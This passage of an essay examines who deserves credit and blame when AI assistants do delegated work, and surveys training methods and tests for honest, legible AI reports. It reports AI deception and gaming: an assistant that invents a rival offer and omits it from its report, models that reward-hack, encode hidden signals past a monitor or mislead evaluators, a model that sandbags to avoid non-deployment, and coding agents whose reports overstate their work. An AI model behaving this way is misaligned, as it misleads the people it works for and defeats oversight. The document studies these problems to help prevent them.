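The shop owner can truthfully tell another trader that she has cut her delivery costs by 15 per cent. But she couldn't explain the routes that produced nine points of the saving, and she didn't know about the lie that produced the other six. She may deserve less credit than the trader gives her, and the carriers may still hold her responsible for the lie.

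### What makes a result someone's achievement

Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, argue that automation can produce good results that no worker can claim as an achievement. They call this an achievement gap. It is the counterpart of a responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and nobody clearly deserves the blame. They judge an achievement by four things:

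- how valuable the result is
- how much the person contributed to it, other than by luck
- what it cost the person in effort, time or stress
- whether the person acted voluntarily.

A lottery winner fails the second condition, because buying the ticket helped to cause the win but the rest was luck. Effort matters less than one might expect. Mozart may have composed an opera more easily than a lesser composer would have, but the opera is no less an achievement.

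People who direct machines usually keep more of the credit than people who maintain them or follow the machines' orders. But Danaher and Nyholm think directors also lose some credit when the machine is opaque. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, worked out its own strategies, which surprised its designers. They deserve credit for the program, but not for its winning moves.

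Understanding affects the second of the four conditions, though it isn't itself one of them. Someone who understands a method can notice when it is going wrong and correct it, so her success depends less on luck. Understanding is not enough for credit, since a student can follow a proof perfectly without having helped to find it. It isn't always necessary either, because a film producer can deserve credit for picking a good director without knowing how to direct.

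The shop owner is a bit like the producer. If she chose the assistant for its record and then compared her bills, the saving on the routes was not pure luck. She can take credit for running the shop well, but not for devising the routes. She deserves no credit for the lower prices, which the assistant got by cheating the carriers.

In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter separates a weak claim, that automation may open some achievement gaps, from a strong one, that it may leave people with fewer chances of achievement on balance. The shop owner's routes support only the weak claim. Even if she has lost one achievement, she may achieve more overall if she spends the time she saves on opening a second shop.

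### Less credit for good results, the same blame for bad ones

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argue in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* that AI affects credit and blame differently. A person has to show some effort or talent, or make some sacrifice, to earn credit, but can earn blame just by being careless. A student who hands in a good essay written by ChatGPT therefore deserves little credit, while someone who publishes a harmful article without checking it can deserve full blame, whoever or whatever wrote it.

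*Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 1,802 people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore. Each read about Robin, who publishes a blog post after only skimming it. In different versions of the story, Robin writes the post without AI, uses a standard chatbot, or uses one trained further on Robin's own writing. The post turns out to be full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants then gave Robin between 0 and 100 points of credit or blame.

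The table shows how the average changed when Robin used the standard chatbot instead of writing by hand. It omits Singapore, where a programming error spoiled the results for the handwritten post.

| Country | Credit for the useful post | Blame for the harmful post |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | −18.5 | +11.4 |
| United States | −24.7 | +5.5 (not significant) |
| China | −11.8 | −3.1 (not significant) |

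Participants in all three countries gave Robin less credit but still blamed Robin. With the personalised chatbot, however, Robin's credit was not significantly lower than for writing by hand. Some participants explained that the chatbot's output drew on Robin's own earlier work.

These results fit the asymmetry, but Robin was careless in every version of the story. The experiment therefore can't show how people would judge a user who checked everything she could and whose assistant hid the harm from her, which is closer to the shop owner's situation.

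### How people share credit with an AI

He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, asked 155 employees of a large technology company to imagine writing something at work with a partner. The partner was an AI for 77 employees and a colleague for the other 78. The employees rated who should get credit for various contributions, on a scale from −3 (the participant is the sole author) through 0 (equal authors) to +3 (the partner is the sole author).

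| What the partner did | AI partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
| Added new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |
| Wrote about half the text | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| Wrote the whole text when asked | 1.85 | 2.47 |
| Wrote the whole text without being asked | 2.48 | 2.04 |

People generally gave the AI less credit than they gave a colleague for the same work, although the differences in the second and last rows could be due to chance. Some said that a person still had to start the work, direct it and answer for it.

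The last two rows are closest to the case of a user who chose the goal but not the method. The AI got 0.63 points less credit when the user had asked for the text than when it wrote the text unprompted, so the user got some credit for asking, but not much. A score of 1.85 is close to the point on the scale where the AI is the main author and the user gets only an acknowledgement.

People often give AI less credit when they put their own names to a text. Draxler and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, named this the AI ghostwriter effect. In their first experiment, 30 people published postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. Each person wrote one postcard, edited one written by an AI, chose one from three that an AI had written, and received one ready-made from the AI. Most felt that the ready-made postcard belonged more to the AI than to them, yet 23 of the 30 did not name the AI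 as an author. Almost the same number left the AI off the edited and chosen postcards.

In that experiment, people had to think of crediting the AI themselves. A second experiment gave 96 people a list of possible authors, and 26 per cent (25 people) left out the AI, compared with 77 per cent in the first. When people believed that a human ghostwriter called Sasha had written the postcard, 17 left Sasha out. Some compared the AI to a word processor, which nobody credits. The stakes of a postcard are low, and people may be more careful with a job application or a scientific paper.

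Earp and colleagues point out that a person has a reason to keep quiet about AI help if admitting it lowers her credit without reducing her blame. Institutions that want honest disclosure have to counter that incentive.

### Rules for people who publish AI's work

Most publishers refuse to list an AI as an author, because an author has to answer for the work. Publishers differ on how authors may use AI and what they must disclose. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned AI-generated text in 2026. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) replaced the ban with a duty to disclose any substantial use, and human authors remain fully responsible.

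The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has a similar disclosure rule for 2027 but doesn't rely on it alone. Its *Explaining the New Policies* describes the problem as papers on important questions by people who don't understand the question, the field or their own result. The organisers also feared a sharp rise in submissions. STOC received about 800 papers in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. Its public list shows 1,665.

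Each author may therefore appear on at most five papers. Submissions carry their authors' names so that people stand behind their work. Anyone can read the submissions, which should discourage unfinished drafts. An author must also record a 20- to 30-minute talk explaining the result and the ideas behind the proof. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

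The talk tests understanding, so it can't show who had the ideas. It is also a rather weak test, because only one author has to appear and viewers can't ask a recorded speaker unexpected questions. An author could therefore rehearse an explanation that an AI had written. A researcher who understands the proof but explains it badly could fail the test. STOC calls the rules experiments and allows authors to ask for exceptions.

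A paper on minimum spanning trees shows why understanding and invention need separate credit. The problem is to connect all the points in a network using links with the smallest total length. For decades, computer scientists had sought a deterministic linear-time algorithm, which makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published one. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. The three verified, simplified and clarified the work.

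They could presumably give an excellent talk about the algorithm, but they don't claim to have invented it. Checking and simplifying a hard proof takes skill, and other researchers benefit from a version they can follow. Their statement lets readers credit them for that work without crediting them for the invention.

Universities have more at stake than conferences, since they hire people for what they will do next. According to Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026), a group of theory faculty has urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, in addition to any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. An interviewer can change an assumption and ask which parts of the argument fail, which isn't possible with a recorded talk. The limit also removes the reward for publishing many papers. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job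 Search Meta*, notes that many European funders and hiring committees already judge people on a few chosen papers.

Such tests may undervalue people who are good at getting results from AI. A researcher who picks the right problem and recognises a promising answer has done something useful, even if she struggles to explain every lemma. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, suggests separate submission tracks, partly because papers written almost entirely by AI are becoming more common. Separate tracks would let a conference publish a valuable result without treating its authors as experts on it.

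### A discovery with a disputed history

The spanning-tree authors knew which ideas had come from the AI, but it can be harder to find out where the AI got them. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence that scientists use to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system did.

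Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, according to *The New York Times* in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

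Both sides could be telling the truth. Two groups searching the same public databases can find the same enzymes, and scientists often make the same discovery independently at about the same time. In that case the Copenhagen team would still deserve credit, and Anthropic's account would be fair. If people at Anthropic steered the agents towards the enzymes, they deserve some of the credit that went to Claude. If the Copenhagen work somehow reached the agents, Anthropic unknowingly announced another group's discovery as its own. The published facts do not show that this happened.

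A user who can't follow her assistant's methods can't tell these cases apart by looking at the result. She would need a record of the instructions people gave the agents, the data the agents searched and any private material they could read. Checking the proofs, as mathematicians did with OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, wouldn't help, because it tests whether a theorem is true, not who thought of it first.

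### Who answers for what an assistant says

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket at the ordinary price and claim the reduction within 90 days. But according to another page of the site, which the chatbot had linked to, travellers couldn't claim the reduction afterwards, and the airline refused to pay.

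In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay a passenger about C$650 in damages after its chatbot misinformed him. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal answered that a company is responsible for everything on its website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check the chatbot's answer against other pages on the site.

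The shop owner is in Air Canada's position towards the carriers, since she chose to let software write to them for her. But she is in Moffatt's position towards the assistant's maker, because she relied on a report that left out the lie. Unlike Air Canada, which could test its chatbot, she has no practical way to test her assistant. The decision doesn't settle her case, because it doesn't bind other courts and it concerned a company's chatbot rather than an assistant acting for a customer.

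American contract law gives a user little protection for failing to check what her assistant did. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every state has adopted, two parties can form a contract through their programs even if nobody reviewed what the programs did.

Agency law might go further. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* includes liability as one of its three principles for governance. Although agency law doesn't apply directly to software, two of its doctrines fit the shop owner's case well.

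Apparent authority binds a principal to an agent's act if something the principal did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent had permission. The shop owner gave the assistant her business email account, so the carriers could reasonably take its messages as hers. The Restatement also makes principals liable for some false statements that agents make with apparent authority. The carriers might therefore be able to cancel the price cuts or claim their losses from her, even though she never authorised the lie.

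The other is ratification, in which a principal adopts an act afterwards. If she finds out about the lie and keeps the lower prices, a court could treat the lie as her own. Under the Restatement, a person normally hasn't ratified an act if she didn't know the material facts, unless she knew her information was incomplete and went ahead anyway. Telling the assistant to leave out awkward details would therefore be a poor defence.

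### Blame for methods the user never saw

Making her pay the carriers can be fair even if she did nothing wrong. She chose to use the assistant and gained from the lie, while the carriers had no say in either. If she owed them nothing, users would also have a reason to choose assistants that lie well and report little.

When she reads "new carrier terms" that morning, she has not been careless and does not deserve blame, unless something should have made her suspicious. She would deserve blame if she had caught the assistant exaggerating to a supplier last month and still left it in charge of her email, or if she had told it to get the discount by any means. She would also deserve blame if she said nothing to the carriers once she knew. The asymmetry that Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe therefore holds for careless users, but not for every user whose assistant does harm.

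The shop owner can't pass the blame to the assistant either. Popa argues in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that AI systems can't be morally responsible, because even the smaller goals they set themselves serve goals that people gave them. Responsibility leads back to the people who designed and deployed the system. The shop owner wanted to save money, but the assistant's readiness to lie for that goal came from how the company trained it. Unlike her, the company could have tested for that readiness.

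It therefore seems right that she should compensate the carriers and that the company should compensate her, at least if it knew or should have known that its assistant invented offers. She may have trouble making the company pay, because its terms of service may limit what she can claim and it may hold the records she needs to show what the assistant did.

### What a useful disclosure would include

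Disclosing only that "AI was used" would help neither the carriers nor a hiring committee. IHS's *Nature essay on AI, authorship, and responsibility* describes researcher Robert Braun's proposal that scientists specify where AI shaped their contributions. In 2023 Porsdam Mann and colleagues recommended that authors state whether, how and why they used a language model, and include the prompts and resulting text in an appendix. They would exempt small changes such as rephrasing a few sentences. Such an appendix works for one conversation with a chatbot, but hardly anyone would read one covering 2,000 steps.

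People also don't reliably remember what the AI contributed. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) traced how goals developed in 638 real collaborations. According to *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), which summarises this line of work, AI may have little influence on the overall direction but more on detailed requirements and small decisions, and users don't always recognise these as the AI's. A disclosure therefore needs to use a record made during the work.

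*CreditMap* used 250 questions about who had done what to test how much information different records preserve. A detailed log was enough to answer 94 per cent of them correctly, a standard list of contributor roles was enough for 18 per cent, and a yes-or-no statement about AI use was enough for none. The test did not measure whether anyone would read a detailed log. The study also found that reviewers thought detailed logs fairer, but AI models played the reviewers.

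*When No One Owns the Judgment* points out that even a complete log can't settle how much credit a contribution deserves or who must answer for it. A short statement can at least give readers what they need to decide. It should identify who chose the goal, which ideas or steps came from the AI, what private material the AI could see, what a person checked and how, what nobody involved can explain, and who will answer questions. The log can be kept for disputes like the one over the enzymes.

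The shop owner needs to tell different people different parts of what happened. If she describes her saving to other traders, she could write, "I set the target and compared the bills. An AI planned the routes, and I can't explain how." She needs to tell the carriers, "Our AI assistant told you that a rival had offered us a lower price. There was no such offer, and you are free to go back to your old rates."

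## Training assistants to use and explain legible methods

The shop owner can tell the carriers about the lie only if her assistant tells her first. How a company trained the assistant largely determines whether it tells her and whether it picks methods she can follow. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a person or program gives each attempt a score, called a reward. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the high-scoring ones.

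The simplest reward depends only on the result. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, it amounts to this:

R = 1 if a checker finds the final answer correct, and R = 0 if not

This formula doesn't include the steps. Two delivery plans that both cut costs by 15 per cent earn the same reward, even if the shop owner could check the first in five minutes and could never follow the second. If the reward grows with the saving and the obscure plan saves slightly more, training favours it.

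In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for right answers to primary-school maths problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and they later became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to check a solution became slower and less accurate.

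### Rewarding the steps

One remedy is to reward the assistant's steps, either along with the result or instead of it. In 2022 Stuhlmüller and Byun, of the research lab Ought, argued for supervising an AI system's process on tasks such as reviewing scientific studies. Someone who asks whether iron supplements would help them may never find out whether the advice was right, but they can judge whether the assistant found the relevant trials and read them properly.

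Stuhlmüller and Byun argued that the results of long tasks are hard or impossible to collect, while people can demonstrate and rate short steps. They also worried that a capable system would learn to game any measure of its results. But they saw that developers might still train on results, because training a whole system towards one measure nearly always improves that measure. The system's parts then stop having separate jobs that people can understand. Research on image recognition and language had already adopted this kind of training.

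Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared feedback on a model's steps with feedback on only its final answers, using school maths problems. In the simplest comparison, models got 22 to 24 per cent of final answers wrong with either kind of feedback. Feedback on steps made more difference to the working. Among solutions with the right final answer, the share with a mistake in the working fell from 14 per cent in the best earlier system to 3.4 per cent in theirs.

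Uesato and colleagues recommend rewarding results when they can be checked reliably and completely, and rewarding the steps otherwise. By that rule, a developer could reward a route optimiser for reducing mileage, but shouldn't base the reward for emails to carriers only on the discount they win.

In 2023 Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, rewarded steps on a much larger scale. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) describes their data, in which people labelled 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral. The steps came from GPT-4's solutions to competition problems. In a sample of 1,152 steps, the labellers marked about one in nine as a mistake. A second model was trained on such labels to score new steps. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), models trained this way give more reliable scores than models trained only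 on final results.

Few developers can afford 800,000 human labels, so researchers have looked for cheaper ones. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a method called Math-Shepherd, which scores a step by having a model finish the solution from there several times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. Under this method, a step that no person could follow will score well if it usually leads to a right answer.

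*LeanPRM* gets its labels from Lean, the proof-checking language, and uses them to train a model that reads proofs in ordinary language. This restores a real test of each step, but it tests only whether the step is valid, and a reader may still not understand a valid step.

An assistant's actions are harder to label than steps in a proof. Asking a carrier for its price list is neither correct nor incorrect in itself, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that researchers who score such actions have to estimate their value from the eventual outcome. The scoring models can also be biased, and an assistant can learn to exploit their mistakes, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out. Rewarding steps can also make the work harder to read. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that it can produce overly long chains of reasoning, which the shop owner would have little time to read before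 opening.

### Approval in place of later rewards

Steps that each look harmless can add up to a scheme nobody would have approved. In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tried to stop training from rewarding such schemes. Their method resembles Christiano's approval-directed agents.

At step i, in situation sᵢ, ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to choose the action aᵢ that maximises

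r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

Here r is the reward for a step, E means the expected value, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA drops everything in the square brackets and trains the model to maximise

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens after the action. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

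Suppose an assistant in training has until Friday to cut a shop's delivery bill. It could start by moving fuel costs to another sheet, so that Friday's bill looks smaller, or by asking carriers for quotes. With invented numbers and γ = 1, the two methods compare the actions like this:

| First action | Immediate reward | Overseer's approval | Reward on Friday | Ordinary total | MONA total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
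| Move the fuel costs | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Ask for quotes | 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Ordinary training favours moving the fuel costs because of the reward on Friday. MONA favours asking for quotes, because the overseer sees little point in moving the fuel costs. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognise the trick.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small simulated settings. They used the same feedback for ordinary training and MONA, so the methods differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

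In the first setting, a language model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned a reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem, and another if the program passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. A model trained with MONA earned less reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

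In the second, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model avoided the penalties but passed the information on through its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's more doubtfully. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it did about as well as possible without that information.

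The loan experiment shows that legible text can hide information from its readers. Anyone could have read the ordinary model's summaries, but hardly anyone would have noticed that they contained a code.

The third setting was a simple game in which an agent earned a point for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a block go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead used a block to obstruct the camera and then scored twice, while the MONA agent pushed in one block as intended. When the researchers added errors to the overseer's approval, the agent had to count a few more steps of later reward to do the job well. Even with large errors, they could find a number of steps that let the agent do the job without learning to obstruct the camera.

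The overseer must judge the plan rather than its results. In one version of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model went on to make, and the hidden signals about nationality reappeared. For the same reason, they rule out step labels like Math-Shepherd's, which depend on whether a step leads to the right answer.

MONA also gives up good methods whose value the overseer can't see. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Training with MONA would probably not produce such a move. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring instead. Since then, Mythos 5 has attacked a stranger's software, so developers may want to reconsider that advice, at least for assistants that deal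 with outsiders.

MONA can't prevent a bad action that earns its reward in a single step. The shop owner's assistant, for example, invented a rival offer in one email. An overseer who didn't know the offer was false would probably have approved the email as good bargaining.

### When training rewards persuasion

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA model can still get more reward by influencing its overseer to think an action is more useful than it is. Rewarding assistants for explanations that people find clear would create the same problem, because a wrong explanation can also seem clear.

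*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how serious this can be. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a model to earn high scores from a second model that imitates people's ratings. The researchers gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and gave ten student programmers ten minutes to judge each program. The programmers could run the programs and write their own tests.

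| Task and source of reward | Judgements that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the models were trained, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their answers, although the models were hardly more often right. In the first row, people's judgments became less accurate than coin tosses. People were still making an effort, since they used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before.

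The models had become better at defending wrong answers. On the reading questions, they made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and kept their arguments consistent. Their faulty programs passed the tests that people tended to write. The programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate parts. In one case, a program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27 per cent of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58 per cent of the full set and usually failed the evaluator's first test.

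These were small models, and people with more time might have caught more mistakes. The programming reward came from two simple tests that imitated how people check code. But nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone, and the general chatbot ratings came from a source that companies widely use. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actually correct answers, the models misled people far less often. This suggests that developers should reward a convincing explanation only after checking that the answer is right.

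### Writing for a less capable reader

Kirchner and colleagues combined those two requirements. They used maths problems with known answers, so a program could check every result, and trained two models against each other in rounds:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. A much larger model, the prover, receives a problem and a role. In its helpful role, it earns a reward for right solutions that convince the verifier. In its sneaky role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
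3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions to the training data and train the verifier again.

The aim is a helpful prover whose work can be checked, which requires completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are right and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. No real model meets either condition perfectly. The sneaky prover keeps looking for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, and the verifier learns from them.

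The verifier has to be the right size. In the main experiment, it had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak solutions that were hard to follow. When it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but still hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to it.

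Kirchner and colleagues then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. Over the rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged them about as well as they had judged the model's original solutions, although the model now solved many more problems. The sneaky prover's mistakes also became harder for people to spot, but that comparison came from a pilot study with design flaws. The researchers were surprised that writing for a small model also helped people.

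The method produces less accurate answers than rewarding right answers alone, a loss called the legibility tax. OpenAI reported that the method achieved half as much improvement in accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final scores at about 60 per cent with the method and 80 per cent with rewards for right answers alone.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that this loss of accuracy was larger than necessary because they had asked one model to find the answer and explain it clearly in the same text. Kim and Lee therefore split the tasks between a solver, which is trained only to get the right answer, and a translator, which rewrites the solution for a small verifier and must keep the solver's answer.

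| Model | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, so almost all of the tax disappeared. Kim and Lee also reduced the translator's reward when it made a wrong answer from the solver convincing. But they didn't test whether people could follow the translations, which they describe only as generally shorter and more structured. They also point out that their version of the ordinary game gave the prover no room to reason before writing its solution, which may partly explain its poor score.

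Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it gives the same answer as the original. A translation can meet that standard without accurately describing what an assistant did and why. The difference may not matter for a proof, or for a clear argument that the shop owner's new routes are shorter. But if she read a clear argument that her carriers could afford to lower their prices, she would not learn why they had lowered them.

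### Rewarding an honest report

OpenAI has also tried training a model to report its own misconduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking:

1. The model answers a request and earns a reward for the answer in the usual way.
2. A further message asks the model for a report on that answer.
3. The model lists the stated and unstated instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or difficult judgements.
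4. A separate model scores the report for honesty. This score has no effect on the reward for the answer.

A model that cheated therefore keeps whatever it gained and earns an extra reward for admitting it. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although some of the counts were false. It admitted in its report that it had not met the requirement.

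OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to elicit misbehaviour. On average, it broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. This figure depends on both how often the model misbehaves and how often it then fails to confess. If it broke instructions in a fifth of its answers, for instance, it would have failed to confess in 22 per cent of those answers. OpenAI attributes most of the missed confessions to genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed.

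*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model might not learn to cheat on the report as well. If a false report would fool the judge half the time, the model earns more reward by being honest whenever the judge would accept an honest report more than half the time. The judge usually should accept an honest report, because a model that rigged a test can point to the line where it did so, and checking that line is much easier than searching a whole program for faults.

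An experiment with a weak judge supports this. The judge, which was bad at counting words, scored both the model's answers and its reports. The model learned to fool the judge in its answers, for example by giving false word counts, but its reports became more honest until it reported nearly all of its failures.

The same reasoning can favour silence when the misconduct is subtle. Suppose a judge would notice an omitted trick in only 1 of 1,000 reports, but would misunderstand an honest explanation of the trick, and mark it down, in 1 of 20. The model would score higher by admitting a few trivial faults and leaving out the trick. Developers could penalise serious omissions more heavily, or plant opportunities to cheat so that they know what an honest report should contain. But a planted opportunity is easy to explain in a sentence, so an assistant would probably be less tempted to leave it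 out than to leave out an obscure way of distorting a measurement.

Reports can also be accurate about what a model did but not about why. Barak and colleagues found that, on most tests, further training made the model more likely to admit that its bad behaviour broke a particular instruction, but it seemed to get worse at this on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. In that test, the model had read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50 per cent. It often admitted to giving wrong answers but did not explain that it was trying to stay below the limit.

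A report also depends on the model's own list of what people wanted from it. Barak and colleagues warn that a model might answer every question honestly and still leave out something nobody knew to ask about. The shop owner never told her assistant not to lie, so it would report the lie only if it counted honesty towards the carriers among her unstated instructions.

A related paper, *Spilling the Beans* (2025), used 770 short exchanges to train models to say truthfully whether their last answer to a factual question was correct. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), these models also became more willing to admit to hidden goals in adversarial tests. *Split Personality Training* puts the honest reporter in a separate set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts). These weights stay inactive while the model does its main task, so training the reporter can't make the main work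 worse. OpenAI's confessions use the same weights for both, so training a model to confess could in theory make its main work worse.

### Which obstacle each method removes

Four obstacles can keep the shop owner from following her assistant's methods, and each kind of training helps more with some than with others.

| Training method | Something left out | Too many steps | User lacks training | Nobody can explain it |
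|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step rewards from people | Only if raters notice | No, and may add steps | Only if raters know no more than the user | Discourages steps that raters can't follow |
| MONA | Removes the reward for some hidden schemes | No | Only if the overseer knows no more than the user | Discourages plans that make no sense to the overseer |
| Prover-verifier games | Not directly | Perhaps, by making solutions clearer | Yes, if the verifier is a good stand-in for the user | Can justify an answer without explaining how the model found it |
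| Confessions | Yes, if the model recognises what matters | Partly, by giving a short report | No | No |

The table is a judgement based on how the methods work, since none of these experiments followed a user through a long delegated task. A company could most easily fool itself about the obstacles in the third column. Its overseers may be engineers, who would readily approve code that the shop owner can't edit. To train an assistant to write code she can edit, the company would need raters or a small verifier with about her level of programming skill.

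For the routes, something like Kim and Lee's translator would serve her best. The optimiser could keep looking for the shortest round, and a second model could turn its answer into a comparison of miles and arrival times that she can check.

In the carrier example, an honest report is more useful, provided it comes before the emails go out. Under OpenAI's method, the assistant reports after it answers, and the answer could be a draft. If the assistant had to report on each email before sending it, the shop owner could read "We have no such offer from a rival" and delete the claim before the email went out.

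## Testing whether an assistant's account of its methods is true and understandable

A company that has trained its assistant to report honestly still has to find out whether the training worked. Its tests could measure any of four things:

- Whether the account mentions what the assistant did. The shop owner's morning report left out the invented offer.
- Whether the account gives the real reasons. The assistant might write that it replaced her spreadsheet because the file was damaged, when it had only found code easier to work with.
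- Whether the intended user understands it. "Moved the surcharge table into a config module" could be true and still not tell her that she can no longer change the fuel surcharge.
- Whether the user would have objected to what the assistant did. She would object to the lie, but hardly to the order in which the assistant opened her files.

The last of these concerns the action rather than the account, but it determines which omissions matter. A report that describes only ten of 2,000 steps may be excellent if those ten include every material fact.

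### Comparing reports with logs

To learn what a report omits, researchers need a record that the assistant didn't write. Software that runs coding agents usually logs every command and file change, so most of the evidence comes from programming.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) used the logs of real coding sessions. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical final report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about 9 per cent of the actions, which isn't a fault in itself.

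Their finding about plans is more worrying. When agents followed their stated plans, their reports tended to match the log. The further they strayed, the more their reports resembled the plan instead of the log. An assistant that planned to "renegotiate carrier rates" but bluffed instead might report that it had renegotiated them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't infer any intent from this.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found that 162 of 435 reports (37 per cent) contained at least one claim that the log contradicted or didn't support. They also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them, and 69 per cent of these overstated how well the work had gone. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but had uploaded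 the work to the wrong place. The tests were real, so a user who looked for signs of honest effort would have found some.

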